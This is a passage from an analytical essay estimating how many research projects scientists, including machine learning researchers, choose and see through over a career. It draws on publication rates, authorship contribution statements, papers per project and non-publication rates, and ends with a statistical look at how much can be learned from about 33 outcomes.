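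A scientist's rank among her peers is easier to predict. In *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes*, Kwiek and Szymula (2025) followed 320,564 scientists in 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023. They ranked each scientist's productivity against that of others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, giving more weight to papers in prestigious journals. Of the 32,063 scientists in the top tenth in mid-career, 52 percent had already been there early in their careers, and only 162 (0.5 percent) had risen from the bottom tenth. The top group was just as stable between mid-career and late career.

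Scientists mostly keep the same rank by publication rate throughout their careers, so early differences add up. Two scientists who each work for thirty years, one publishing one paper a year and the other four, finish 90 papers apart. If scientists traded ranks every decade, their lifetime totals would be fairly similar.

The study gives two figures for the total number of articles these scientists wrote, 16.3 million and 30.7 million, which would mean an average of 51 or 96 each. The larger total may count an article once for every late-career scientist on it, in which case 96 would be the average under full counting. I don't treat either average as settled, and both describe a select group, since the study included only scientists with at least ten articles.

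### Differences between fields

Publication rates differ about as much between fields as between career stages. *Productivity of a Scientist* gives the average number of publications per faculty member over five years in American doctoral programs, from 1.2 in history to 10.5 in chemistry. Within the biological sciences, ecologists averaged 5.1 and pharmacy researchers 9.5. At these rates, thirty years as a professor would produce 7 publications in history, 31 in ecology, 57 in pharmacy and 63 in chemistry.

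The complete careers that Huang and colleagues studied show a similar pattern with much lower totals, because they include everyone who left early:

| Field | Papers, men | Papers, women | Years, men | Years, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 17.0 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| Biology | 16.6 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| Chemistry | 16.1 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Engineering | 8.2 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Psychology | 7.4 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
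| Mathematics | 7.1 | 5.6 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| Computer science | 5.4 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

Mathematicians publish less than half as many papers as physicists, although their careers are nearly as long. They publish about one paper a year, compared with one and a half for physicists.

The total for computer science is misleadingly low because computer scientists publish mainly in conference proceedings, while Huang's main data source consists largely of journals. Way and colleagues used a database that covers conferences, and the professors they studied averaged about 82 papers, roughly fifteen times as many. Most of the difference presumably arises because Way and colleagues counted only professors, while Huang counted everyone who had published at least twice, but some of it comes from the choice of database.

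Fields probably differ less in how many outcomes a person sees than in how many papers she writes, because they divide research into publications of different sizes. A historian may put five years of work into a book, which counts as one publication, while one of the leading physics journals limits papers to four pages. The ninefold gap in publications between chemists and historians is therefore probably larger than the gap in outcomes they see.

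### The most prolific authors

The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote or co-wrote 1,475 papers with 511 colleagues, or about two papers a month for sixty years. He had no job and no home, and traveled from one mathematician's house to the next, working on problems with each host for a few days. If each paper had answered a question he helped choose, he would have seen far more outcomes than the rough limits of 20 and 120 that Alon's and Olah's remarks imply for a forty-year career. Such a high count is easier to reach in mathematics than in most fields, because a mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

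*Too much of a good thing?* examined 163,993 medical researchers who published on epilepsy, rheumatoid arthritis, or kidney or liver transplants between 2008 and 2012. About 99 percent had fewer than 20 publications in those five years, but the most prolific had a median of 93, not counting letters and editorials. The median member of the continuously publishing core took sixteen years to produce about that many.

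The study then looked at what the ten most prolific authors on each topic had written. One had published 32 letters and 22 reviews but only one report of a clinical trial. Another had published 34 trial reports, 19 reviews and 3 letters. A trial report can contain a new result, while a review mostly summarizes other people's results, so the long list with only one trial report represents very few outcomes. The most anyone published in a single year was 43 items of all kinds, and the most trial reports was 15. One person is unlikely to have designed and followed all 15 trials.

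Lab technicians in some fields have such lists too. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, their names are on more than a hundred papers, and occasionally on as many as a thousand, although few people would credit them with the ideas.

### Totals by career stage

The table below combines these figures into rough totals for a scientist who spends four years on a doctorate, four as a postdoc and thirty leading her own research. The totals use full counting, so they include papers on which she was one of many authors.

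The middle values for the doctorate and postdoc come from splitting the average at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. The low values assume that the doctorate leads to no paper and the postdoc to one, and the high values assume 2.5 papers a year. For the independent career, the low value is the average publication rate of ecology faculty, the middle value is about halfway between the rates for ecology and chemistry, and the high value is the median rate of the continuously publishing core. Individual researchers can fall well outside this range, particularly historians and those who mostly teach.

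The last row covers a different population, the authors Huang and colleagues studied. Most of these authors left research long before retirement. The row's low and high values are the averages for mathematics and physics, with men and women combined.

| Career stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate (4 years) | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Postdoctoral years (4 years) | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Independent career (30 years) | 30 | 50 | 175 |
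| All three stages together | 31 | 57 | 195 |
| Average for everyone with at least two papers and more than a year between first and last | 7 | 12 | 16 |

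## How much machine learning researchers publish

Machine learning needs a separate estimate because many tests of AI research judgment, including the one by Wen and colleagues, use ideas from this field. Machine learning researchers also publish mainly in conference papers, which journal databases undercount, and their projects tend to be short.

Submissions to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning meetings, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives 30,709 for 2026. Most of this roughly threefold increase comes from growth in the number of researchers, rather than in the number of papers each one writes.

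### Papers per person

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI conferences have become unsustainable. One reason they give is that publication rates per author have more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. They calculated this by dividing the number of AI papers by the number of "effective" faculty members, rather than authors, using 2015 to 2024 data from CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments. A professor who works in two areas counts as half a person in each.

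Suppose a professor has five doctoral students, and each leads one paper a year with her as the last author. This method gives five papers per person, although six people did the work and each student has only one paper. The figure of 4.5 is therefore closer to the output of a research group than to that of a typical author. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether they count a paper by two professors once or twice.

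In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted the computer science papers on arXiv, an open server where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication. They divided the count for a given year by the number of people who had at least one paper there that year.

| Computer science papers on arXiv | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per author a year, full counting | 1.54 | 2.36 |
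| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 |
| Papers per author a year, fractional counting | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The last row is the first row divided by the second. The average author's name now appears on 50 percent more papers than it did around 2011, but each paper has 80 percent more authors, so the average person's share of the output has fallen. In the AI categories alone, papers per author rose by about 70 percent under full counting and fell by about 10 percent under fractional counting. Teams have also grown at NeurIPS, where the average number of authors on an accepted paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

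These averages include many people who publish in the field only occasionally. About two thirds of the authors in 2025 had posted their first computer science paper on arXiv after 2021, and they averaged a third of a paper each under fractional counting. Many entrants aren't new to research, since about three quarters of those who arrived between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. An experienced biologist who helps with one machine learning paper, for example, would lower the average.

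People active in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output by 41 percent, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year under fractional counting. If their papers had the usual 4.75 authors, each person's name was on about 4.7 papers in 2025. That is close to Chen's figure, although Li and colleagues used different data and a different method. Four to five papers a year, about twice the average for everyone, therefore seems a reasonable estimate for an established researcher under full counting.

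By Chen's measure, this rate was less than half as high a decade ago, so nobody has worked at it for thirty years. Multiplying it by a thirty-year career, which would give about 140 papers, would therefore be a mistake. Chen and colleagues project more than six papers per faculty member by 2030, but this assumes that exponential growth continues.

### Papers that a researcher leads

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author is often the head of the lab. A count of first-author papers is therefore a better guide than a count of all papers to how many projects a doctoral student completes.

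Li and colleagues ranked authors by how many papers they led from 2018 to 2020 and followed the top 5 percent. Among those who led papers in both 2021 and 2025, the median number led was two in both years. The mean rose by about a third because a minority led many more papers.

Direct counts of papers per doctoral student are hard to find, so this estimate is rough. Two papers a year, the median for an unusually productive group, would come to eight over a four-year doctorate. A typical student probably leads fewer, perhaps three to five. That is still more than the three estimated earlier for doctorates in general, especially since the earlier figure included papers that other people led.

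Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, or ICLR, show how much an author's position matters. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, lists the authors who submitted the most papers in 2025:

| Rank among authors | As first author | As last author | In any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7 | 34 | 42 |
| 25th | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| 50th | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 100th | 3 | 8 | 14 |

Each column ranks authors separately, so the person with 42 submissions isn't necessarily the one with 34 as last author. Hardly anyone among these thousands of people led more than three or four papers for one conference. A professor with 34 submissions as last author may have helped choose the question in many of them, but that depends on how she runs her lab.

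Counting submissions also overstates the number of projects, because researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of the papers submitted to it, so one project can easily account for two or three submissions in about a year.

### Submission limits and very long lists

Conferences have responded to the growth by limiting how many papers one person can submit. The limits in 2025 were 25 at CVPR (a computer vision conference), 10 at AAAI, 8 at IJCAI and 7 at KDD, according to *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025). ICLR set a limit of 20 for its 2027 meeting. If an author is still over the limit when full papers are due, the organizers will reject the excess papers at random.

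Few people get close to these numbers. The program chairs of ICLR report that fewer than 0.2 percent of authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and that nobody had more than 20 accepted. They consider even 20 unreasonable, because they find it hard to imagine how one person could contribute meaningfully to that many. They kept the limit high partly to protect junior researchers, who can't always control which papers the head of their lab expects to be on. This is only the chairs' opinion, but it suggests that people who know the field well don't assume a researcher with a long publication list has worked on equally many projects.

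Each conference counts only its own submissions, so someone could submit 25 papers to CVPR, 20 to ICLR and 10 to AAAI without exceeding any of the limits. Zhong suspects that teams would mostly respond to a stricter limit by submitting the same papers with minor contributors left off the author list. He says he has no direct evidence for this, but if he is right, a stricter limit would lower researchers' publication counts without changing how much research they do.

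Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, objects that these limits use full counting, so a paper with twenty authors costs each of them as much as a paper written alone. He proposes a cost that falls as the number of authors, a, rises:

f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞)/Hₐ, where Hₐ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a

Each author has a budget of N₁, the number of papers someone who always works alone may submit. N∞ is the most anyone may submit, however many co-authors they have. If N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20, a paper with five authors counts as about 0.49 of a paper against each author's budget, so a person can submit four such papers instead of two. Shah makes this count fall more slowly than the number of authors rises, for two reasons. If it were simply divided by the number of authors, people could add names to a paper in order to submit more. And under the model of credit he uses, the first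 of five authors gets 44 percent of the credit for a paper, not 20 percent.

ICLR's rules may make publication lists less informative. An author can now submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In practice, qualifying means having published at a major conference or journal in the field. The ICLR chairs acknowledge that this gives qualified researchers a reason to offer their names to papers they didn't work on. Each such paper would add to a researcher's publication count, even though the researcher didn't see its outcome first-hand.

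The most discussed case of extreme output is Kevin Zhu, a recent computer science graduate of the University of California, Berkeley, who claims 113 AI papers in 2025. According to *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers* (General, 2026), a leading AI conference accepted 89 of them for presentation that December. Zhu runs Algoverse, a company that charges students $3,325 for a twelve-week online research course, and many of its students are his co-authors. Hany Farid, who teaches at Berkeley, wrote that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers in a year, according to Futurism.

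Zhu says in Briefly's *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say* that, at a minimum, he helps review the methodology and experimental design in proposals and comments on full drafts before submission. Reviewing a design could count as helping to choose the approach, so some of these papers may be direct outcomes for him. But 113 papers a year is about one every three days, which leaves little time to follow each project from the first idea to the result. He probably learns from most of them more as an editor does, by reading manuscripts.

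### Hundreds of runs, one project

Suppose a student invents a training method with three new components. She compares it with four existing methods on five datasets. She also does an ablation, removing one component at a time to see whether each is necessary. This gives her eight methods to train on each dataset: the full method, three versions with a component removed, and the four existing methods. Because chance affects the results, she trains each one three times per dataset, for a total of 120 runs.

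Two thirds of the 120 runs are repeats, so she gets answers to at most 40 separate questions. From those answers she can learn which datasets are sensitive, which components matter and how large a difference has to be before she should believe it. But she learns only once whether this method was worth half a year of her time.

Some projects involve many more models than this. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models to find the best way to split a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training data. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Someone who followed every run would have seen hundreds of results, all from one project.

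We can estimate the number of projects from how long they take, but that estimate is uncertain as well. Chen and colleagues write that the lifecycle of AI research is often shorter than seven months, but they mean how soon results go out of date, and they didn't measure how long projects last. If a project takes six months and a researcher works on one at a time, she finishes two a year, or sixty in thirty years. This matches the median of two first-author papers a year in Li's productive group, although the paper count leaves out projects that produced no paper.

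A conference's decision is an unreliable measure of how these projects turned out. Arbuzov and colleagues recount that in 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same sample of papers, and that each time the second committee rejected about half of those the first had accepted. A student who treats acceptance as proof that she chose a good project will often draw the wrong conclusion. She can learn from her own experiments whether the method worked, but she may have to wait years to see whether anyone uses it.

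### Research that companies don't publish

A researcher at an AI company might spend three months testing a better way to train models, then see it used in the company's next product. If the company keeps the method secret, she has a direct outcome but no paper. A colleague whose idea failed after three months of testing also has a direct outcome that nobody outside the company can count.

We can't tell from publication data how common this is. More than half of the people who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2021 posted none in 2025, but Li and colleagues point out that this only means they were inactive on arXiv that year. Some left research, but others may have moved to companies and now run more experiments than before. Chen's figure excludes company researchers because it divides by the number of university faculty.

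Company researchers may see more outcomes than academics, since they often have more computing power and don't need to write up every result for a conference. But someone who spends a year on one part of a large model may have had little say in what the team was trying to do. Publication records are least informative for company researchers, including the senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's story.

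### Coding agents and the number of outcomes

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, could let a researcher see more outcomes. Some people expect them to help researchers develop judgment faster, because a researcher who no longer has to write the code can run many more experiments and get feedback sooner. Anyone making the data-volume argument would then be comparing AI with people who see more outcomes than any earlier generation did.

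How much agents help a researcher depends on what was slowing her down. Suppose a six-month project consists of three months of programming, two months of waiting for models to train and one month of thinking and writing. An agent that makes the programming ten times faster shortens the project to 3.3 months, so she can finish about 1.8 times as many projects. Even if the programming took no time, she could finish only twice as many. To do better, she would need more computing power or would have to run several projects at once and give each less attention.

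Raffel, in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, thinks AI systems are probably accelerating many parts of research and cites the rapid rise in submissions as an indirect sign. But the number of authors has also risen, and that rise accounted for 99 percent of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv from 2022 to 2025 if credit for each paper is split among its authors, or 91 percent if only first authors are counted.

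The 41 percent increase among people who kept publishing is better evidence that individuals are doing more, but these people were four years further into their careers. A student who becomes the head of a lab will appear on more papers with or without an agent. The median researcher in the productive group led no more papers in 2025 than in 2021. These data end before the 42 percent jump in NeurIPS submissions in 2026, so they can't rule out a larger effect since then.

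Even if agents increase the number of papers, the number of outcomes people see may not grow as much. The ICLR chairs warn that AI tools can now produce something that looks like a paper for users who can't understand or check its main claims. Such a user learns almost nothing from the paper about whether the idea was good.

Agents will probably improve a careful researcher's tactical judgment first, because the number of runs can grow much faster than the number of finished projects. She will also learn more about choosing projects if she uses the time saved to test more of her own ideas. But if she lets the agent choose the ideas too and reads only its final reports, she will learn more from the results about the agent's judgment than about her own.

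## From papers to projects the scientist chose

To convert a paper count into a count of direct outcomes, we have to correct for three things: scientists sign papers from projects that other people chose, some projects lead to several papers, and many lead to none.

Suppose a cell biologist is an author on 30 papers. She helped choose the question or the approach for 12 of them, and joined the other 18 to run an assay or analyze data. Those 12 papers came from eight projects, because some projects produced more than one. If half of the projects she chose never led to a paper, she chose 16 in total and has seen 16 direct outcomes.

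In general, the number of direct outcomes is

N = P × d / (m × (1 − u))

where P is the number of papers a scientist has signed, d is the share whose question or approach she helped choose, m is the number of papers per published project, and u is the share of her chosen projects that ended without a paper. Multiplying P by d leaves the 12 papers she helped choose. Dividing by m turns those papers into eight published projects. These are a share 1 − u of all the projects she chose, so dividing by 1 − u gives the total of 16.

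The formula works for long careers and for averages over many people, but it can fail for a single beginner. If the microbiology student's riskier idea leads to no paper, P is zero and so is N, even though she has seen one outcome. This doesn't distort an average over hundreds of students, because some students' published projects make up for others' unpublished ones.

### Who chose the project

Some journals list what each author did. The Public Library of Science (PLOS), which publishes mainly biology and medicine, has done so since 2003. For years it asked authors to pick from five standard tasks, including conceiving and designing the experiments.

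Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues, in *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production*, collected these statements from 87,002 articles published between 2008 and 2013. The articles had 632,799 authorships, counting one for each author on each paper. In 45.6 percent of authorships, the author had helped conceive and design the experiments, which is an average of 3.3 of the 7.3 authors per article.

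In 2016, PLOS switched to a finer list of 14 roles, including "conceptualization". Li, Zhang and Larivière (2023), in *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems*, compared the old and new contribution statements in 198,465 PLOS ONE articles. Their counts for both periods combined give almost the same share, about 46 percent. The figure is about 43 percent for women and 47 percent for men, so women helped choose a slightly smaller share of the projects behind their papers.

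This is the best available estimate of d, but it could be too high or too low. A postdoc who planned a single control experiment could say she helped design the experiments, even if she had no influence on the project's question or main method. The new list also has a separate role for methodology, so the count for conceptualization would miss an author who chose the method but not the question.

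The statements are also self-reported. In *The Division of Labor in Teams*, Haeussler and Sauermann (2016) point out that powerful team members may negotiate for credit they didn't earn. They think this problem is limited, because an author who claims a task also takes responsibility for any mistakes in it. Some authors may have done very little. Larivière and his co-authors cite studies that found honorary authors on 18 to 19 percent of sampled biomedical articles.

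Haeussler and Sauermann analyzed 12,995 PLOS ONE papers and found that, on average, about 55 percent of a paper's authors helped conceive the study, a higher share than Larivière found. Their figure is higher partly because they averaged over papers, so a paper with two authors counts as much as one with twenty, and in small teams a larger share of the authors helps plan the study. A scientist's d is a share of her authorships, so Larivière's 46 percent is the better figure here.

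In teams of two, 90 percent of authors helped write the paper, compared with 32 percent in teams of twenty. The share who helped plan the work fell similarly, while the share who did experiments fell only from 63 percent to 51 percent. A scientist who mostly publishes with large teams therefore tends to have a low d, however many papers she has published.

People who conceive experiments also tend to be more senior than those who perform them. In Larivière's data, they had published their first paper 13.2 years earlier on average, compared with 6.8 years for people who performed experiments. Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020) extended this to whole careers in *Task specialization across research careers*. They trained a statistical model on PLOS statements to predict the roles of 222,925 medical and life scientists on all their papers, then sorted the scientists into three groups: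 leaders, who tend to conceive studies and write them up; specialists, who mostly perform experiments and analyze data; and a supporting group, which does less of everything.

Among scientists 5 to 15 years past their first paper, 84 percent of the leaders went on to the next career stage, compared with 30 percent of the specialists and 16 percent of the supporting group. Some of those who didn't had started too recently to get that far, so these figures don't give true dropout rates. The model also predicts roles partly from how long people have been publishing and how much they publish, which could exaggerate the link between leading and staying. Still, people who choose their own projects are plausibly more likely to have long careers. If so, the d of a professor who has worked for thirty years is probably above 46 percent. Leaders in mid-career were first or last author on 62 percent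 of their papers, so 0.6 seems a reasonable upper value for d.

All of these figures describe biology and medicine. About 88 percent of the articles in Larivière's sample came from biomedical research and clinical medicine, where teams divide the work more than teams in mathematics do.

### Why fractional counting is a poor substitute

Fractional counting gives each of a paper's *a* authors 1/*a* of a paper. It looks like a simpler way to correct for co-authors, since it doesn't require knowing who did what. It is sensible for comparing the output of countries or departments, because each paper's shares add up to one, so no paper is counted twice.

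But when a professor and her student choose a question together, both see the whole outcome. On average, 3.3 people got a direct outcome from each PLOS article, while the fractional credits for an article add up to one. Fractional counting would therefore understate the number of direct outcomes by a factor of more than three, even before we add the unpublished projects.

Fractional counting also treats all co-authors alike. Suppose a professor and a technician are co-authors on the same 100 papers, each with ten authors. Fractional counting gives them ten papers each. If the professor helped choose 60 of the projects and the technician none, the numbers we want are 60 and zero. Giving the first or last author a larger share wouldn't fix this, because the shares of each paper would still add up to one.

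*Breakdown of the robustness property of Lotka's Law* (1992) showed that fractional counts don't follow Lotka's law either. The information scientist Abraham Bookstein had argued that the law keeps its shape under many changes in how one measures output, but this change is an exception. When whole papers are counted, everyone who has published once has a total of one, and these people form the tall first column of Lotka's table. Fractional counting spreads their totals over 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, depending on how many co-authors they had. It also gives someone with one two-author paper the same total as someone with two four-author papers.

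Lotka's own rule of crediting only the senior author avoids this, and it comes closer to counting the projects that person chose.

### Papers per project

There is much less evidence on how many papers a project produces, because databases record papers and nobody marks which ones came from the same project.

*Publication rates in animal research* followed 158 completed animal studies at two German university medical centers. Each study had an approved protocol, which is a plan for a set of experiments. The researchers found at least one publication for 106 of the protocols. Those 106 had an average of 1.4 publications each, with a range from 1 to 5.

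A project may need several protocols over the years, and would then have more than 1.4 publications. But the count also includes doctoral theses, so a thesis and an article on the same experiments could count as two publications. An m between 1 and 2 seems reasonable for laboratory science.

The number of papers per project, m, is probably rising. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, researchers now more often publish several papers on the same data. In the extreme version, which scientists call "salami publishing", a researcher splits a result into the smallest pieces that a journal will take. A paper can also combine projects, as when a student merges two disappointing studies into one article, and then m is below 1.

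The definition of a project is a bigger source of uncertainty. The 43 prolific physicists mentioned earlier published about 40 papers per problem area. If we counted each problem area as one project, an academic who helped choose the work behind 30 papers would have seen fewer than two outcomes in her career. That seems far too strict, since a physicist surely sees some of her approaches fail within a single problem area.

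### Projects that end without a paper

To measure u, someone has to list projects before the results are in and check years later which of them led to a paper. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) uses such a list, of 221 survey experiments that an American program had selected through peer review and run on representative samples of adults. About half of the experiments had been published, according to *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors.

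About 60 percent of the studies with strong results appeared in print, but only 20 percent of those with null results, meaning no clear effect. Most of the missing null results were unpublished because the researchers never wrote them up, not because journals rejected them. Correcting a publication count for u therefore adds back a disproportionate number of failures.

A later cohort gives a somewhat lower figure. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* covers 169 studies that researchers had registered on the Open Science Framework, a website where they can record their plans in advance. After at least four years, the researchers had made 104 of them public and left 38 percent unshared. When asked why a study remained unpublished, they most often mentioned practical matters, such as lack of time or a change of jobs, followed by null results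 and journal rejections. A missing paper therefore doesn't always mean the idea was bad.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where research on patients needs approval from an ethics committee. In *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees*, Schmucker, Schell and colleagues (2014) combined 17 cohorts of approved studies and estimated that 46 percent of the studies are published in a journal. For 22 cohorts of studies from trial registries, the estimate was 54 percent. Both estimates are consistent with an average u of about a half.

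Publication rates vary widely around these averages. Schmucker and colleagues calculated that the rate in another cohort could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 72 percent for approved studies, and from 13 to 90 percent for registered studies. In one American psychology department, only 41 of 159 approved studies led to a publication. Some studies may also be published after the researchers stop checking, which would make the estimate of u too high. No more than 30 percent of studies came out within two years of completion.

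The value of u also depends on whether we count from approval, from the start of the study or from its completion. Blümle, Meerpohl and colleagues (2014), in *Fate of Clinical Research Studies after Ethical Approval*, followed 917 studies that the ethics committee at the University of Freiburg had approved between 2000 and 2002. Researchers started 807 of them, completed 576, and published 363 of the completed studies in full. *A multi-state model analysis of the time from ethical approval to publication*, a later paper on the same studies, reports that researchers stopped another 128 early. In all, 419 studies led to an article, whether or not researchers completed them as planned. So u is 37 percent of the completed studies, 48 percent of those started and 54 percent of those approved.

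The middle figure fits our definition best, because it includes studies that researchers abandoned but not those they never started. Many approved studies never start. *Publication rate in preclinical research* reports that the animal experiments in 20 of 87 approved applications were never carried out.

A low u can mean only that somebody insisted on a report. *Avoiding waste of research resource* (Turner, Wright and colleagues, 2013) checked 628 projects from a British health research program that has its own journal for final reports, and found that 93 percent had published one. Those projects presumably went wrong about as often as other projects. If every funder insisted on reports, scientists would have longer publication lists and a lower u, but they would see the same number of outcomes.

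All these cohorts leave out the ideas that a scientist tried on a spare afternoon and gave up. By the time a project has an ethics approval, a registration or a grant, someone has thought about it for months and persuaded other people that it is worth doing. For all the projects a scientist chooses, u is therefore probably above a half, but nobody has measured by how much. There doesn't seem to be any such cohort for machine learning, where a researcher can start a project without telling anyone.

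### Borderline cases

The definition of a direct outcome is clear when a scientist thinks of a question, works on it alone and publishes the answer. Few projects are like that, so it helps to apply the definition to some less clear cases.

In high-energy physics, everyone who takes part in an experiment signs the paper, generally in alphabetical order, and one paper from 2015 had more than 5,000 authors. Most of them built or ran some part of the equipment, so the result isn't a direct outcome for them. But someone listed fortieth could also be the person who proposed the measurement, since the order only reflects surnames. Contribution statements may not help identify that person. Larivière and his co-authors suspect that physicists' statements reflect a custom of sharing credit more than an equal division of the work.

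If a lab head with ten students helps each one choose a question or an approach and follows the project to its end, all ten projects count for her. Each project also counts for the student if the student had a say in the choice. If each project takes two years, she sees five outcomes a year, or 150 in thirty years. If half of the projects go unpublished and the rest produce an average of 1.5 papers each, her name would be on about 112 papers. A colleague who leaves all these choices to her students and only comments on their drafts could have as many papers but hardly any direct outcomes.

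**If a supervisor gave a student her topic**, whether the project counts as one she chose depends on how much he left open. If he also specified the method, it doesn't count, because she carried out his choice. If he asked why some bacteria survive an antibiotic and left her to work out how to investigate it, the project counts, because she chose the approach. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues found no leaders among scientists in the first five years after their first paper, which suggests that many early papers don't meet this standard.

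**A project dropped after two weeks** counts if the scientist had begun the work, but an idea she discussed and never tried doesn't. This boundary is vague, which seriously weakens any estimate, because scientists presumably drop many more ideas after two weeks than after two years. If we also counted everything that someone tried for an hour, the number of outcomes in a career could run into the thousands, and most would be closer to single experiments than to projects.

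### Estimates for different careers

The table below applies the formula to several careers. The first set of inputs uses assumed round numbers, and the second replaces them with measured values where any exist. Each set lists P, d, m and u in that order.

| Career | Assumed inputs | Direct outcomes | Inputs with data where possible | Direct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral graduate | 4, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 4 | 3, 0.46, 1.4, 0.5 | 2 |
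| Academic, 30 years | 75, 0.4, 1.5, 0.5 | 40 | 50, 0.46, 1.4, 0.5 | 33 |
| Machine learning researcher, 20 years | 90, 0.3, 1, 0.5 | 54 | 60, 0.46, 1, 0.5 | 55 |
| Author of 1,000 papers | 1,000, 0.05, 1.5, 0.5 | 67 | No suitable data | |
| Average person with at least two papers | | | 12, 0.46, 1.4, 0.5 | 8 |

The estimate for a doctoral graduate falls by half, and even that may be too high, because students help choose fewer of their projects than the average author does. By the time she leaves university, she has seen the results of about two of her own ideas. For any one graduate, the number could easily be one or five.

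The academic's 75 papers are based on an assumed rate of 2.5 a year for thirty years. Fifty papers is a better middle value for someone who leads her own research, and it lowers her total from 40 outcomes to 33, or about one a year. Both totals lie between the 20 and 120 outcomes that Alon's and Olah's remarks suggest for a forty-year career.

The figure of 90 papers for the machine learning researcher assumes the recent rate of 4.5 a year for all twenty years. Rates were lower in the past, so I use three a year, which gives 60. But a d of 0.3 looks too low. Computer science papers have fewer authors than PLOS articles, and small teams share the planning more widely, so 46 percent is a better guess, though it comes from biomedicine. These two changes almost cancel out. As a rough check, the earlier estimate of two projects a year gives 40 over twenty years.

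The estimate for a scientist with 1,000 papers is only 67 outcomes because it is based on a guess that she helped choose one project in twenty. Over thirty years, she would have signed 33 papers a year and had a real say in fewer than two of them. For publication lists this long, the estimate depends almost entirely on that guess. A technician with 1,000 papers might have seen no outcomes first-hand, while someone who helped choose half of the projects would have seen 667.

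The people in the last row, most of whom left research early, saw about eight direct outcomes on average, or a quarter of the academic's 33.

### The most uncertain input

We can see how much each input matters by changing one at a time for the academic with 40 outcomes. The values for P are the low and high estimates for thirty years of independent research, and the lower value for u comes from the British health program. The other values are assumptions, though the upper value for d draws on the share of papers on which leaders are first or last author.

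| Input | Value that gives fewer outcomes | Total | Value that gives more outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (P) | 30 | 16 | 175 | 93 |
| Share she helped choose (d) | 0.2 | 20 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Papers per project (m) | 3 | 20 | 1 | 60 |
| Share unpublished (u) | 0.07 | 22 | 0.8 | 100 |

The number of papers makes about as much difference as the share of unpublished projects, but anyone can look up how many papers a scientist has written. Her d and m are harder to find, though we could get a fair idea by reading her papers and asking her co-authors. Her abandoned projects may have left no trace outside her notebooks, and she may have forgotten many of them. For an ordinary career, u is therefore the most important input and also the least known.

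The same increase in u also raises the total more when u is already high. Raising u from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the total by an eighth, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it, from 100 outcomes to 200. If scientists abandon nine projects for every one they publish, most estimates in the table above are far too low.

The time available limits how high u can be. If the doctoral graduate with four papers spent a year on each of her two published projects, she had two years left for everything else. With u at 0.8, she would also have had eight unpublished projects lasting three months each, which is believable. With u at 0.95, she would have had 38, lasting less than three weeks each.

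The academic has time for more projects, because a lab can run several at once. If she always has four under way, she has 120 project-years in a thirty-year career. Her 20 published projects take two years each, which leaves 80 project-years for the unpublished ones. If u is 0.8, she has 80 unpublished projects, and they can last a year each, long enough to learn a good deal about whether the idea was sound. If u is 0.95, she sees 400 outcomes, but the 380 unpublished projects last only two and a half months each on average.

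## What scientists learn from their own outcomes

An academic who leads her own research for thirty years sees roughly 33 direct outcomes, by the estimate above. The data-volume argument assumes that she learned to choose projects from outcomes like these. Whether 33 could be enough depends on how much she learns from each one. At a minimum, she learns whether the project worked.

### Successes and failures alone

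Suppose half of the projects in her field succeed, and she succeeds with 60 percent of hers because she chooses them well. The number of projects she needs in order to tell 60 percent from 50 percent is

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.6. The two z values set how strict the test is. With z₁ at 1.96, a scientist who is exactly average has only a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that she is better or worse than that. With z₂ at 0.84, one who really succeeds 60 percent of the time has an 80 percent chance of finding out. The numerator is (0.98 + 0.41)², or about 1.94, and the denominator is 0.01, so she needs about 194 projects. At her rate of about one a year, that would take some 175 years.

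With 40 projects, the standard error of her success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 8 percentage points. She could easily have had 21 or 27 successes with the same judgment. A colleague who succeeds half the time would match or beat her record about one time in five.

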